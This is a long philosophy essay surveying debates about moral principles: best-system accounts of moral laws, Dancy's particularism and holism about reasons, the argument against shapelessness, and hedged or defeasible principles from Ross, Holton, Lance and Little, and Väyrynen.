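Robinson makes the same objection about cases that never occur. Lewis held that to find out what would have happened in other circumstances, we should consider possible worlds whose laws match ours as far as possible. A best-system theorist can use this to infer that Robinson would have been obliged to feed his neighbours' cats if he had promised to. Robinson accepts the inference but objects to the theory's account of what makes its conclusion true. On this account, the actual facts determine the law, and the law determines what would have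 been the case, so his obligation would ultimately depend on what happened with other people's promises. He allows that this may be the right way to think about physics, but he finds it quite mistaken about morality.

The ten promises show that this view can have odd consequences. If nobody had ever needed to break a promise to save a life, the axiom about saving lives would apply to no actual case, and the best system would leave it out. It would then not be a principle that people may break a promise to save a life. Beebee accepts a similar consequence for physics. John Carroll had imagined a world where particles of one kind never enter fields of a certain kind, and claimed that there could be a law about how they would spin if they did. Beebee replies that a law without instances belongs in the best system only if including it improves the system, for example because it follows from an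 axiom that is useful elsewhere. Many people could accept this for particles, but in ethics it conflicts with the widespread view that moral laws would hold even in a world without agents, since such a world contains no right or wrong acts to summarise.

One obvious revision is to have principles summarise all possible cases instead of only the actual ones. Principles would then no longer depend on what people happen to do, which suits the common view that basic moral principles could not have been false. But this revision does not answer Robinson's main complaint, because the verdicts still determine the principles. The verdict about the neighbours' cats also has to be settled before there is any principle, so the principle cannot make that verdict true.

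Moral necessity raises a further difficulty for this view. Lewis defined the physically necessary as whatever follows from the laws of nature. If we define moral necessity the same way, Robinson's obligation to his wife is necessary only in the sense that one sentence follows from others. Robinson thinks the promise itself necessitates the obligation. He adds that the definition makes the necessity of moral laws trivial, since every law follows from itself.

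### Laws that do not govern

Defenders of the best-system account of physics answer the charge that they have reversed the order of dependence by denying that laws of nature govern anything. Suppose it is a law that everyone in a certain physical state raises an arm, and that you are in that state. On Beebee's descriptive conception, this law is partly a fact about what your arm does, and it does not force your arm up.

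Beebee suspects that people expect laws of nature to govern because they compare them with other laws, such as the laws of a country, the rules of cricket or the moral law. She thinks the comparison fails. People can break a moral law or a rule of cricket, unlike a law of nature, and a rule against bowling faster than 500 miles an hour would be pointless because nobody can do it. Rules also come with sanctions, such as prison, a sending-off, guilt or Hell, but particles don't follow laws of nature under threat of punishment.

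This defence is awkward for anyone who wants to extend the account to ethics, because Beebee argues that laws of nature don't govern by contrasting them with moral laws, which she thinks do have authority over us. But the commandment against stealing governs in the sense that it is an instruction to people, whereas Robinson's principles govern in the sense that they make acts wrong. An instruction need not make anything wrong, just as a sign warning skaters to keep off thin ice does not make the ice dangerous. A defender of the moral account can therefore say that acts are wrong because of their own features, as Berker does, and that principles guide people without making acts wrong.

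### Explaining by unifying

If moral principles do not make acts wrong, it is not clear how they could explain anything. The same question arises in physics. Bhogal, himself a Humean, admits in *Humeanism about Laws of Nature* that Humeans have rarely faced it directly. His answer is unification, which means that we explain an event by a law when we show how the event fits into a wider pattern.

Bhogal thinks that unification can also help with the charge of circularity. If laws explain events, and events explain laws, then events seem to explain themselves. Barry Loewer replied that these are different kinds of explanation, one scientific and the other metaphysical. Marc Lange objected that the two kinds can be chained together. For example, an object's mass distribution explains where its centre of mass is, which explains why the object tipped over. Others have replied that this chaining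 sometimes fails. The energy of one particle helps to make a room as warm as it is, and the warmth helps to explain how fast a drop of condensation runs down a glass, but that one particle makes no difference to the drop. Bhogal proposes that a metaphysical explanation can be chained to a scientific one only if it contributes to unification. He concedes that nobody has worked out the unification theory in enough detail.

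Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2024), in *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism*, applies these ideas to morality. He takes a moral principle to be just the sum of its actual and possible instances, and he agrees with Berker that the features of a particular act fully ground its wrongness. The principle contains that fact along with many others that play no part in explaining why the act is wrong. Citing the principle to explain the wrongness is a little like saying that your nose is broken because a blonde assailant hit you, when the assailant's hair colour made no difference.

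However, he denies that a good explanation must always leave out the idle parts. Harris sparrows in the same flock differ in colour, and one biologist may explain this by the birds' status and food supply while another explains it by their genes. Neither is mistaken, because they have different aims. We can likewise explain why Richard Nixon acted wrongly either by tracing the plans, people and secret money behind Watergate or by showing that what he did belongs with other wrong acts.

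Stamatiadis-Bréhier claims that the unifying explanation is better for prediction. Suppose that Tony's killing of Anne was wrong because he clearly intended to kill an innocent person. It does not follow that Katia's similar killing was wrong, because, as particularists would point out, the same feature might count differently in her circumstances. The generalisation that killing is wrong supports the inference to her case. He answers the charge of circularity much as Bhogal does. A particular killing partly makes up this generalisation, and the generalisation explains why the killing was wrong by unifying it with other cases. But the two explanations do not chain together, because listing the parts of a generalisation does not unify the cases.

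This shows that a summary can explain in one legitimate sense, but it is less clear that it can help with prediction. If the generalisation is only the sum of its instances, it includes the verdict on Katia, so nobody can be sure it is true without some reason to think that her case is like Tony's. Stamatiadis-Bréhier replies that if the generalisation holds, we can use it to make predictions, whatever makes it hold. He sets aside the question of how we could know that it holds, but someone facing a new case needs an answer to that question.

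Bhogal discusses a similar worry about physics, which Galen Strawson illustrated with a screen whose pixels change colour at random. By luck, they show a woman walking into a house and putting on a kettle. Because this is luck, we have no reason to expect the kettle to boil. Likewise, if nothing explains why the moral facts fit the summary, its success so far is a poor reason to trust it in the next case.

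### How theories of laws repeated the history of ethics

Callender (2023) points out in *Humean Laws of Nature* that the best-system account closely resembles an older theory in ethics. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that moral claims are about the reactions of an Ideal Observer, who knows everything and is disinterested, dispassionate and perfectly consistent, but is otherwise normal. Similarly, the best system is the one that an observer with complete information and our scientists' standards would choose. The Eureka Machine, a computer program from 2009, is the nearest thing to a working version of such an observer. Its designers rewarded compact and accurate summaries of data from simple systems such as double pendulums, and it produced Newton's second law. But nobody knows how to program all the standards that scientists use.

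Callender thinks ideal observers are likely to produce results that are useless to us. An observer who knew the whole universe would not need laws that also work for small parts of it or that tolerate measurement errors. Our laws do both, so engineers can send a rover to Mars without knowing its exact weight. Firth's observer raises the same problem in ethics, because ordinary people have little idea what it would approve of, and it isn't obvious why they should care.

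Peter Railton's solution in ethics was to replace the observer with an adviser. On his account, what is good for you is what a perfectly informed being would want for you, given your actual psychology and situation, rather than what it would want for itself. Several recent versions of the best-system account have made the same change. Their laws are the generalisations that such an adviser would recommend to creatures who have limited information and cannot see into the future.

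This brings the account very close to its old rival, *projectivism*, which holds that to call a generalisation a law is to endorse its use, not to describe the world. Ramsey himself adopted a version less than a year after writing his note. Barry Ward later worked out a detailed version, modelled on Allan Gibbard's theory that moral judgments express the acceptance of norms. The main remaining difference is over whether claims about laws can be true or false. Even this difference may disappear if calling a claim true does little more than repeat it, as many of Gibbard's allies in ethics came to believe.

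Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that two ideal observers with different upbringings could react in opposite ways to the same act. Opposite reactions are more likely if the observers are replaced with advisers, since good advice depends on who receives it.

### Simple and strong for whom?

Hildebrand (2024), in *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism*, lists three things that the best-system account leaves open: which virtues count besides simplicity and strength, how much weight each has, and what language the system should use. The choice of language alone can determine which system is best. Suppose we introduce the word "shabby" for exactly the five wrong acts in the table. Then "breaking a promise is wrong if and only if it is shabby" decides all ten cases in one line and beats the two-axiom system, although nobody could apply it without looking at the table. Lewis excluded such words from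 physics by allowing only terms for perfectly natural properties, such as having a certain electric charge. This restriction would be far too strict for ethics, since it would also exclude "promise" and "friend".

Many recent defenders of the best-system account say the best system is the one that best serves our interests. Hildebrand thinks this is circular. Something is in your interest if it would advance your goals more than the alternative. Whether a well-paid tutoring job is in your interest, for example, depends on what would happen if you took it and if you didn't. But Humeans usually rely on the laws of nature to settle what would happen. So the laws depend on our interests, which depend on what would happen, which depends on the laws.

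In *From Nomic Humeanism to Normative Relativism*, Gómez Sánchez (2023) finds a related difficulty in the claim that laws are valuable because they pack a lot of useful information into a manageable form. The general principle behind this claim conflicts with our best account of practical rationality, and Humeans may have to give up hope of explaining, without circularity, why laws are worth knowing.

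The moral version avoids Hildebrand's circle. What would advance people's goals depends on the laws of nature, not on moral principles, so a moral theorist can take it for granted. But the moral version faces another circle, because it is a moral question whose interests a set of moral principles should serve, whereas physicists do not have to ask whether it is fair to want to predict eclipses. In a community that hardly ever deals with foreigners, the summary that suits its members best might leave out promises to foreigners. Breaking such a promise would still be wrong, because the verdicts do not depend on the summary, but the community would have no principle against it, because having none was more convenient. If we reply that only fair interests count, we need a principle of fairness before we can start summarising.

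The comparison with physics also depends on which objection is at issue. Bialek (2017), in *Interest relativism in the best system analysis of laws*, distinguishes the objection that laws would depend on minds from the objection that they would be relative. He thinks the best-system account can answer both if it makes laws exactly as relative as scientific practice requires. By the same test, moral principles cannot be very relative, because people use them to settle disputes with others whose interests differ. Someone who has been let down is unlikely to accept a principle that counts as one only because it suits the person who let her down.

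The worry is therefore more serious for morality than for physics if principles are meant to set standards or to justify verdicts to other people. It is much less serious if principles are only meant to be guides, since a guide should suit the people who use it. A nurse and a diplomat may need different short lists of when to keep a secret, and both lists could be good summaries of the same moral facts.

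## Particularism, and the argument that there must be a pattern

Particularists doubt that morality needs principles of any kind, whether they make acts right or only summarise which acts are right. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, calls particularism a family of views, the most radical of which is that there are no true moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends a milder view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism. He allows that there may be some moral principles but thinks that moral thought does not depend on them at all. He regards them as crutches at best, and thinks that relying on them can lead people into moral error.

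If he is right, someone who has learned from cases to tell when breaking a promise is wrong need not be missing anything just because she cannot state a rule. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that she could not have learned this unless the cases had something in common.

### Holism about reasons

Dancy argues separately against absolute principles, which concern the overall verdict on an act, and contributory principles, which concern what counts for or against it. He argues that absolute principles leave no room for moral conflict. Suppose one principle is that all lies are wrong, and another is that all acts that save a life are right. Any lie that saves a life then refutes one of them. But someone who tells such a lie usually still has a good reason to tell the truth, which is outweighed by a better reason to lie.

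Contributory principles allow for this kind of conflict. In 1930 W. D. Ross defended a list of "prima facie duties", such as gratitude, which always carry some moral weight even when another duty matters more. Dancy's objection to Ross is *holism about reasons*, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The standard example is a funny remark. Its being funny is a reason to make it among friends, but may be a reason to keep quiet at a funeral, and may be no reason either way for a witness answering a factual question in court.

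Dancy also gives examples from outside morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red appearance is then a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy stresses that the appearance is no longer any reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. Reasons for action can also change direction. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in people's private lives and breaking it is a way to protest.

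Dancy infers that moral reasons probably vary as well. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be strange if those reasons worked differently from others.

A follower of Ross can reply that the examples use features that are not basic. Funniness matters because it gives people pleasure, and a joke at a funeral may not please anyone. Perhaps pleasure, unlike funniness, always counts in favour of an act. But a torturer's enjoyment of his work hardly counts in favour of torture. Finding a feature whose effect could never change is harder than it looks. Still, holism allows that some features count the same way in every actual case. It claims only that any feature that is a reason could count differently in some possible case.

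In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy names several ways context can affect a reason. Suppose you promised to help a friend move house. The promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to make it is an *enabler*, a condition that lets the promise count as a reason without being a further reason. A release from the promise by your friend would be a *defeater*, because the promise would no longer give you a reason to help. An *intensifier* makes an existing reason stronger. For example, if a stranger needs help, the fact that you are the only other person around strengthens your reason to help her.

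Defeaters are easy to confuse with reasons on the other side. If you promised to help a friend move but take an injured child to hospital instead, the promise still counts, and you probably owe your friend an apology. If she released you from the promise, you owe her nothing. Ross's principles can describe the hospital case, where a stronger duty outweighs the promise. They have more trouble with the release, because they imply that a promise always has some weight.

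### Seeing what a situation requires

Holism raises the question of how anyone keeps track of so many reasons that change with the context. John McDowell, who drew on Aristotle and influenced many particularists, answered by comparing moral knowledge to perception. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes a kind person as someone who is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her and does not work out what to do from a principle of kindness.

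Suppose a man returns to work a week after his wife's death. One colleague asks how he is coping, and another talks about football as usual. Either could be the kind thing to do, depending on the man, the moment and who else is in the room. A colleague who gets it right may be able to say afterwards that the man looked as if he wanted to be left alone, but that doesn't amount to a rule about widowers. McDowell thought that however carefully people drew up a code for such matters, they would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong.

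Dancy explains what an experienced judge knows by comparing it to knowing the meaning of "and". Someone who thought that "and" always joined two claims would be puzzled by "two and two make four", and by "John and Mary lifted the boulder" when neither could have lifted it alone. Competent speakers understand these sentences, and Dancy doubts that they do so by comparing them with some central use. They know a range of contributions the word can make. Similarly, he thinks a person who understands cruelty knows a range of ways an act's cruelty can matter, and this lets her recognise new ones.

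These descriptions fit much of moral experience, but they do less to explain how people acquire the skill, or why two people who have it so often agree about a case new to both.

### Holism and a finite code

Dancy argues that if holism is true, so that the effect of every feature can change with the context, it would be a "cosmic accident" for a set of principles to capture morality.

Väyrynen has replied that holism is compatible with principles, as have Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge in their joint work. A principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. McKeever and Ridge imagine a utilitarian who thinks that pleasure counts in favour of an act if and only if the pleasure is not malicious. On this theory, pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, but the theory still consists of principles without exceptions.

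We can treat promises in the same way:

*That you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless someone extracted the promise by force or fraud, the other person has released you from it, or what you promised to do is immoral.*

This principle may be incomplete, but holism does not show that it is. The principle allows for enablers and defeaters by listing them, without making the absence of force an extra reason to keep the promise.

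Dancy can accept that holism and a finite code are compatible, because he claims that it would be a coincidence if both were true. But it is not clear that it would be. The exceptions in the principle about promises are connected. Force and fraud both prevent free agreement, and a release removes the other person's claim. Someone who understood this could add an exception for promises made in a delirium without waiting for a case to come up. If the exceptions are connected in this way, it is no accident that a short list covers them. We would have to examine promises, lies and so on to find out whether they always are, because holism does not imply an answer either way.

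The requirement that the code be finite also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry on the debate describes "principled particularism", a position associated with Richard Holton, which holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A person could then always find a principle for the case she faces but never finish writing the code.

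McKeever and Ridge have also argued that principles better explain practical wisdom. In *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, Leibowitz defines practical wisdom as the ability to acquire moral knowledge in a wide range of situations, examines two of their arguments, and defends a particularist explanation instead. The dispute is partly about whether people could know how a feature counts in a new case if they had no general idea of what might stop it from counting. Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from the more basic ability to use the word "right".

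### Shapelessness

The argument that there must be a pattern is directed against *shapelessness*, the claim that the acts a moral word covers share nothing that can be picked out in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of wrong acts. These include killings, lies and injuries of many kinds, and on this view they share no non-moral feature, such as reducing happiness, and have only their wrongness in common.

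McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but "tin opener" is not a category in physics. A physicist who knew the mass, shape and material of each one would have no reason to group them together until somebody explained what they are for. McDowell thought something similar could be true of moral words. A person might understand why certain acts belong together only if she already understood the moral word for them. Someone who did not understand cruelty might then be unable to add new cases to a list of cruel acts, however long and detailed the list was.

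Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience, which guarantees that an exact copy of a wrong act is also wrong. A copy of a tin opener is also a tin opener, but a physicist cannot learn from this what the original has in common with an opener of a quite different design.

Some particularists deny that they are committed to shapelessness. Dancy objects that his view does not depend on a gap between the moral and the natural. Even if rightness turned out to be a natural property, he would deny that the other natural properties that make acts right have a shape that connects them to it. Tsu replies that philosophers understand particularism in many ways, and that the version with shapelessness is worth examining whether or not Dancy holds it.

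### Learning "right" from examples

The argument against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* can be set out in five steps:

1. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across.
3. The best explanation of this ability is that right acts have something in common, which learners have latched on to.
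4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects.
5. So right acts have something non-moral in common, and rightness is not shapeless.

Few people would dispute the first step, since nobody lives long enough to meet every right act. The second step assumes that people mostly get things right, though not that they have an answer for everything. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that a competent speaker may sometimes judge correctly that it is indeterminate whether a word applies. Tsu notes that experimental work by Joshua Knobe, Shaun Nichols and others might lead someone to doubt that people mostly get things right, and to suspect that they have only a jumble of dispositions to make moral judgments. Tsu does not rely on this objection, because the experiments are open to more than one interpretation and defenders of shapelessness usually agree that people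 are competent with moral words.

The assumption still affects what the argument can prove. Children in the community that sees nothing wrong in breaking promises to foreigners could also learn this view from examples and easily apply it to new foreigners. So the skill shows that there is a pattern in wrong acts only if the people who have it are mostly right about which acts are wrong.

The third step is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival explanation of the same ability would weaken it. Dancy's entry describes a similar argument for principles, that unless moral judgment is magic, it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim less, since they do not say the learner knows a principle, even implicitly. They also need not reject holism. In their promise example, learning that a life was at stake changes the verdict on the broken promise,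 and a complicated enough pattern could include such changes.

Without the fourth step, a particularist could easily reply that right acts share only their rightness, and that this is what learners recognize.

### What four games have in common

Wittgenstein's discussion of games suggests the third step is false. People learn the word "game" from a few examples and apply it to new games, but Wittgenstein thought games have nothing in common beyond being games. They are like members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking. Many philosophers think moral words work the same way.

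Tsu sets out the idea with four games, G1 to G4, and three features, F1 to F3. We can fill in the details as follows:

| | Uses a ball (F1) | Has opponents (F2) | Played at a table (F3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: throwing a ball against a wall | Yes | No | No |
| G2: tennis | Yes | Yes | No |
| G3: chess | No | Yes | Yes |
| G4: patience | No | No | Yes |

Each game shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games do have something in common, because each has at least one of F1, F2 and F3. They call this a *disjunctive commonality*.

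Using "or" this way may look like a cheat, because if "or" is enough to create a common feature, then the four games also share the feature of being G1 or G2 or G3 or G4. Any four things share a feature of this kind, and Wittgenstein would never have denied that. Tsu accepts that this second disjunction is trivial but thinks the first is not, because it is about the games' features and not just the games themselves.

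The difference matters when we consider a fifth game, such as draughts. Draughts is not on the list of four, so the list cannot help anyone classify it. But draughts has opponents and is played at a table, so someone who had learned to look for F1, F2 or F3 would count it as a game. She would also count a lawsuit, which has opponents, and a family dinner, which takes place at a table. The feature that all and only games share, if there is one, must therefore be far more complicated than "F1 or F2 or F3". It also cannot contain irrelevant parts. Anything that satisfies "F1 or F2 or F3" also satisfies "F1 or F2 or F3 or involves picking one's nose", but as Tsu points out, no defender of principles wants that sort of shape.

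Supervenience lets us build an endless list of wrong acts, which is the moral equivalent of "G1 or G2 or G3 or G4". Nobody could have learned "wrong" by learning that list, because a learner encounters only a tiny part of it and no entry helps with the next. So if the argument from learning succeeds, it establishes more than supervenience does, namely that whatever people learn must be compact enough for them to learn from a limited number of cases and apply to others.

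### Other explanations of the skill

Jay Garfield used this last point against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If people can learn the common feature, he argued, it must be short and clear. But hardly anyone has tried to say what all games have in common, let alone succeeded, and the common feature of right acts is presumably no easier to state. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people may learn to recognise a feature without being able to describe it. Tsu thinks they would then need to explain how this happens, and that we may remain sceptical until they do.

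Garfield's argument puts too much weight on whether people can describe what they have learned. Native speakers of English say "a big red balloon" and reject "a red big balloon", though most of them could not state the rule. People recognise a friend's face from a new angle. Neural networks can also learn to sort cases without anyone having written down what the cases share. The pattern in right acts probably can't be put into words briefly and clearly, as Garfield's argument shows, but it may still be simple enough to learn.

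A second reply comes from the psychology of concepts. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds more quickly than they do penguins. She explained this by proposing that people learn a concept from the features of typical examples, which other examples may lack. Dancy used this work in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that people acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can allow. Tsu adds that if people recognized birds by a shared feature, there would be no obvious reason for penguins to take longer.

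But Rosch's timings are evidence about how people recognise birds, and they leave open what birds have in common. People who know about bats and penguins count the penguin as a bird and not the bat, even though only the bat flies, so they must be using something besides resemblance to a robin. Even where people do classify by resemblance to typical examples, "close enough to these examples in these respects" is still a pattern they can apply to new cases. Prototype theory counts against a single feature shared by every instance, but not against a pattern in this looser sense. It also fits awkwardly with Dancy's account of "and", on which a competent speaker does not need a limited set of central cases.

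Tsu draws a similar lesson from default reasoning, in which people who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that he flies, then withdraw the inference when they hear that he is a penguin.

The most far-reaching objection comes from the problem of *rule-following*. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two but who, on reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. All his earlier work fits the rule his teacher meant, but it also fits the rule "add two up to a thousand and four after that". Any set of examples fits countless rules, so the examples cannot by themselves explain why people pick one rule over the others. McDowell thought the explanation lay in what people share, such as interests, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous.

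Tsu illustrates this with a traditional Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. An outsider could watch the dance several times and notice what the performances share without seeing why anyone would call it piety. To learn the word, he has to learn to see the dance as people in that community do. McDowell can allow that acts of piety have a non-moral shape, since he claims only that people could learn the word even if the acts had none.

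This is a good objection to the idea that people simply find a pattern in the examples. How learners interpret the examples depends on what the learners are like. But people who share an outlook still respond to some acts and not to others, and they agree about new ones. Something about the acts must prompt the response, even if only people with that outlook would think to group those acts together.

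Tsu also uses rule-following to question whether consistent use of a word shows that the things it covers are alike. Someone could consistently apply the invented word "grue" to whatever looks green if examined up to today and whatever looks blue if examined later. A real example is "jade", which people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu grants that both are "jadeite or nephrite" but dismisses this as trivial, just as it would be trivial to say that all thefts and killings are thefts or killings.

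The jade example is less trivial than the list of four games, however. A jeweller who knows that jade is jadeite or nephrite can correctly classify a stone she has never seen. "Jade" therefore has a pattern that people can learn and even state briefly. But the statement doesn't explain why the two minerals belong together, and that explanation has to come from the history of how people used them.

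### Do moral words need non-moral similarities?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith support the fourth step with a further argument. They regard it as a platitude that "predication supervenes on nature", meaning that words apply to things because of how the things are. If right acts had nothing non-moral in common, they argue, we would be applying one word to a collection of acts with no underlying order, and it would be incredible that we did so consistently. They illustrate the platitude with the demands people make in moral arguments. Defenders of abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they do not oppose spectacles.

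Tsu divides the platitude into two claims. The first is that the same word applies to two things that are similar in natural respects unless there is a good reason it should not. The second is that the same word does not apply to two things that are dissimilar in natural respects unless there is a good reason it should. Shapelessness conflicts only with the second claim, and only if people have no good reason, such as a shared form of life, to use one word for the dissimilar things.

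The examples about abortion and spectacles both support the claim about similar things, because each is a challenge to justify treating two similar practices differently. Neither shows that it is suspicious to call two very different acts wrong. People routinely condemn acts as different as tax fraud and torture, and they don't need to defend condemning both.

Tsu also objects that similarity depends on how we measure it. Jadeite and nephrite are very different by a chemist's standards but may be much alike by a carver's. Until Jackson, Pettit and Smith say which standard they have in mind, it is hard to tell whether right acts are "a mess". Tsu adds in a note that the phrase overstates the case, because things with no common feature can still be more or less orderly.

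The promise example offers a better defence of the fourth step, because new non-moral information is enough to change the verdict. If the person judging is finite, whatever in her sorts that information into right and wrong cannot be an endless list. McDowell could object that she sees the situation as cruel or kind from the start, so the information is never purely non-moral. But she must have learned to recognise cruelty from what people say and do, and the same question arises about how she sorts those words and actions. Her judgments therefore probably follow a non-moral pattern, though perhaps a very complicated one.

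### Having a pattern, stating it and explaining by it

Three claims about right acts are easily confused: that they have a pattern, that someone can state it, and that it explains why they are right. The argument from learning supports the first, provided that people mostly apply "right" correctly. The rival accounts of the skill do not remove this support, because people could pick up a pattern through typical examples or shared ways of seeing. But these accounts make it doubtful that the pattern consists of one non-moral feature that every right act has.

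The pattern could exist without anybody being able to state it. Tsu obscures this when he says that if right acts had a common natural feature, we could codify morality by a principle connecting that feature with rightness. That is true of a feature as easy to state as maximising happiness, but not obviously of the "enormously complex" commonality that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have in mind. A particularist could therefore give up shapelessness and still deny that anyone will ever codify morality.

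It also doesn't follow that the pattern explains why the acts are right. Among living animals, all birds and only birds have feathers, so a child who identifies birds by their feathers will classify new ones correctly. But an animal is a bird because of its descent, and feathers are only a reliable sign of that. Similarly, a child might learn "wrong" by noticing which acts upset people. She would be correct in most cases, but a theft that nobody discovers is wrong even though it upsets no one. Even if she refined her test until it never failed, that would not show that it identified what makes acts wrong.

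McNaughton and Rawling doubt that reasons form a pattern from a purely descriptive point of view, but they think finding one would still leave the question of normativity open. On their view, it may be an ordinary descriptive fact that an act would save a life, but it is not a descriptive fact that this is a reason to do it.

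## The view that moral generalisations are true but allow exceptions

The view that moral principles are defeasible generalisations lies between the view that they are exceptionless rules and the view that there are no moral rules. It holds that "lying is wrong" is true even though some lies are not wrong, and that the principle is more than a report of a tendency because it helps to explain why the other lies are wrong. Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* compares the principle with "ravens are black", which hardly anyone would withdraw after seeing an albino raven.

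Two cases help to compare versions of this view. In the first, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people think it is right to lie to him. The second is the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. The game is no fun unless they lie a great deal. The lie to the murderer may still be bad in some way that the victim's life outweighs, whereas it is hard to find anything bad about a lie in Diplomacy.

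### Ross's prima facie duties

W. D. Ross's list of prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930) includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning kindnesses, distributing benefits justly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. The term "prima facie" is misleading because it suggests that the duty may turn out to be an illusion. Ross thought each of these considerations always counts, but he did not think exceptionless principles could settle what a person ought to do overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty.

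Väyrynen (2024), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, sketches how a follower of Ross would explain why it was wrong to miss an appointment one had promised to keep. Missing it broke the promise and did not help to fulfil any weightier duty. Lying to the murderer at the door does help to fulfil a weightier duty, protecting the victim, so it is not wrong.

The game Diplomacy is a harder case for Ross. If lying always counts against an act, a player who lies about her plans for Belgium has done something slightly bad, which the pleasure of the game must outweigh. But Ross traced the duty not to lie to an implicit undertaking to tell the truth, which people give when they enter into conversation, and Diplomacy players give no such undertaking. This answer is sensible, but it means that breaking an undertaking always counts against an act and lying counts only when it breaks one.

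Ross came close to the same issue in a later book, where he discussed people who enjoy cruelty. He argued that pleasure is not good in itself and seems to have concluded that nobody has a prima facie duty to promote their own pleasure. Väyrynen points out that this conclusion follows only if such a duty could not have an exception for vicious pleasures. Many later philosophers have allowed exceptions of this kind, some because of holism about reasons.

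### Holton's "that's it"

Richard Holton, the principled particularist, suggests that moral principles contain an unspoken clause, "that's it". We can set out the reasoning about an ordinary lie like this:

1. This act is a lie.
2. That's it.
3. If an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong.
4. So this act is wrong.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "that's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes the one about lying, given the facts. The argument remains valid when we hear about the murderer, but we learn that step 2 was false, because a principle about protecting innocent people supersedes the one about lying. Holton can therefore accept the exception without giving up the principle or ordinary deductive reasoning.

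To excuse the Diplomacy players, he needs another superseding principle, perhaps that people may deceive each other in games they have agreed to play. This gives the right verdict, but it treats the game as one more case in which one principle supersedes another.

Gomes (2007), in *Princípios Morais, Argumentação e Particularismo*, argues that the "that's it" premise involves a vicious circle. The circle might arise because the principle about protecting people presumably has its own "that's it" clause. That principle then applies to the murderer only if the principle about lying does not supersede it, and vice versa. Somebody has to decide which principle gives way, because the clause only states the result of that decision.

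### Lance and Little's privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little understand "lying is wrong" as a claim about privileged conditions, in which the fact that an act is a lie always counts against it, though other things may count in its favour. One of their models is "fish eggs develop into fish". Most fish eggs are eaten or die before they do, but the sentence is still true and informative. Biologists at this level of theory look for what interfered when an egg fails to become a fish, but see nothing more to explain when it becomes one.

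Both the murderer's visit and the game of deception can count as departures from privileged conditions. Lance and Little do not need a rival principle to explain why a lie in Diplomacy is innocent. The players agreed to allow lying, and they did so in circumstances where lying counts against an act in the usual way. If the host had lied about the rules to get people to play, that would have been an ordinary lie. The exception therefore depends on the normal case, and someone who understood only the game would not understand why its lies are acceptable.

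Lance and Little also discuss a harsher version of the case at the door, in which an agent of a government death squad is looking for someone's activist daughter. On their account, the parent may have no reason at all to tell the truth. Ross's official view is that the parent does have a reason, however small, but that the daughter's life easily outweighs it.

Lance and Little still need to explain why some conditions are privileged. According to Väyrynen, they treat this as a basic fact about the nature of lying, or of pain, which people grasp in understanding what lying or pain is. He doubts this view, because a person can know what pain is without knowing in which conditions it is bad. Robinson instead reads them as holding that such natures depend on what serves our purposes when we theorise. On either reading, the account offers little help to two people who disagree about whether a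 case is privileged.

### Väyrynen's hedged principles

Väyrynen suggests that conditions are normal for a reason when whatever makes it a reason is present. He calls this factor the reason's *normative basis*. His principle about lying is, roughly:

*That an act is a lie is always a reason not to do it, provided that the act has whatever feature makes lying a reason against an act.*

The principle leaves open what the feature is, and Väyrynen illustrates this with two simple theories. One is that lying is wrong because it undermines the useful practice of trusting what people say. The other is that lying is wrong because the listener is owed the truth. Each theory predicts that the exceptions are the lies that lack the feature it identifies.

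Both theories can excuse the lies in Diplomacy. The lies are innocent on the trust theory if they do not make people less trusting away from the board, and on the other theory because the players consented to a game that involves lying. The theories would disagree if a game left a group of friends unable to believe each other afterwards. The trust theory would then imply that there had been something against those lies, while the other theory would not.

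The theories also have the same implication for lying to the murderer. If people can be owed the truth, a man who wants it in order to kill somebody is presumably not owed it. On the trust theory, lying to him does not undermine a beneficial practice, because a practice that always gave us a reason not to lie to such people would hardly be beneficial. Under that practice, anyone could put others under a duty to be truthful just by setting out to harm an innocent person and asking where to find them.

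Kantians can also accept the hedged principle. On the strictest reading of Kant, every lie fails to treat the listener as an end, so every lie has the relevant feature and the principle has no exceptions. Whether "lying is wrong" has exceptions is therefore a moral question that the form of the principle does not settle.

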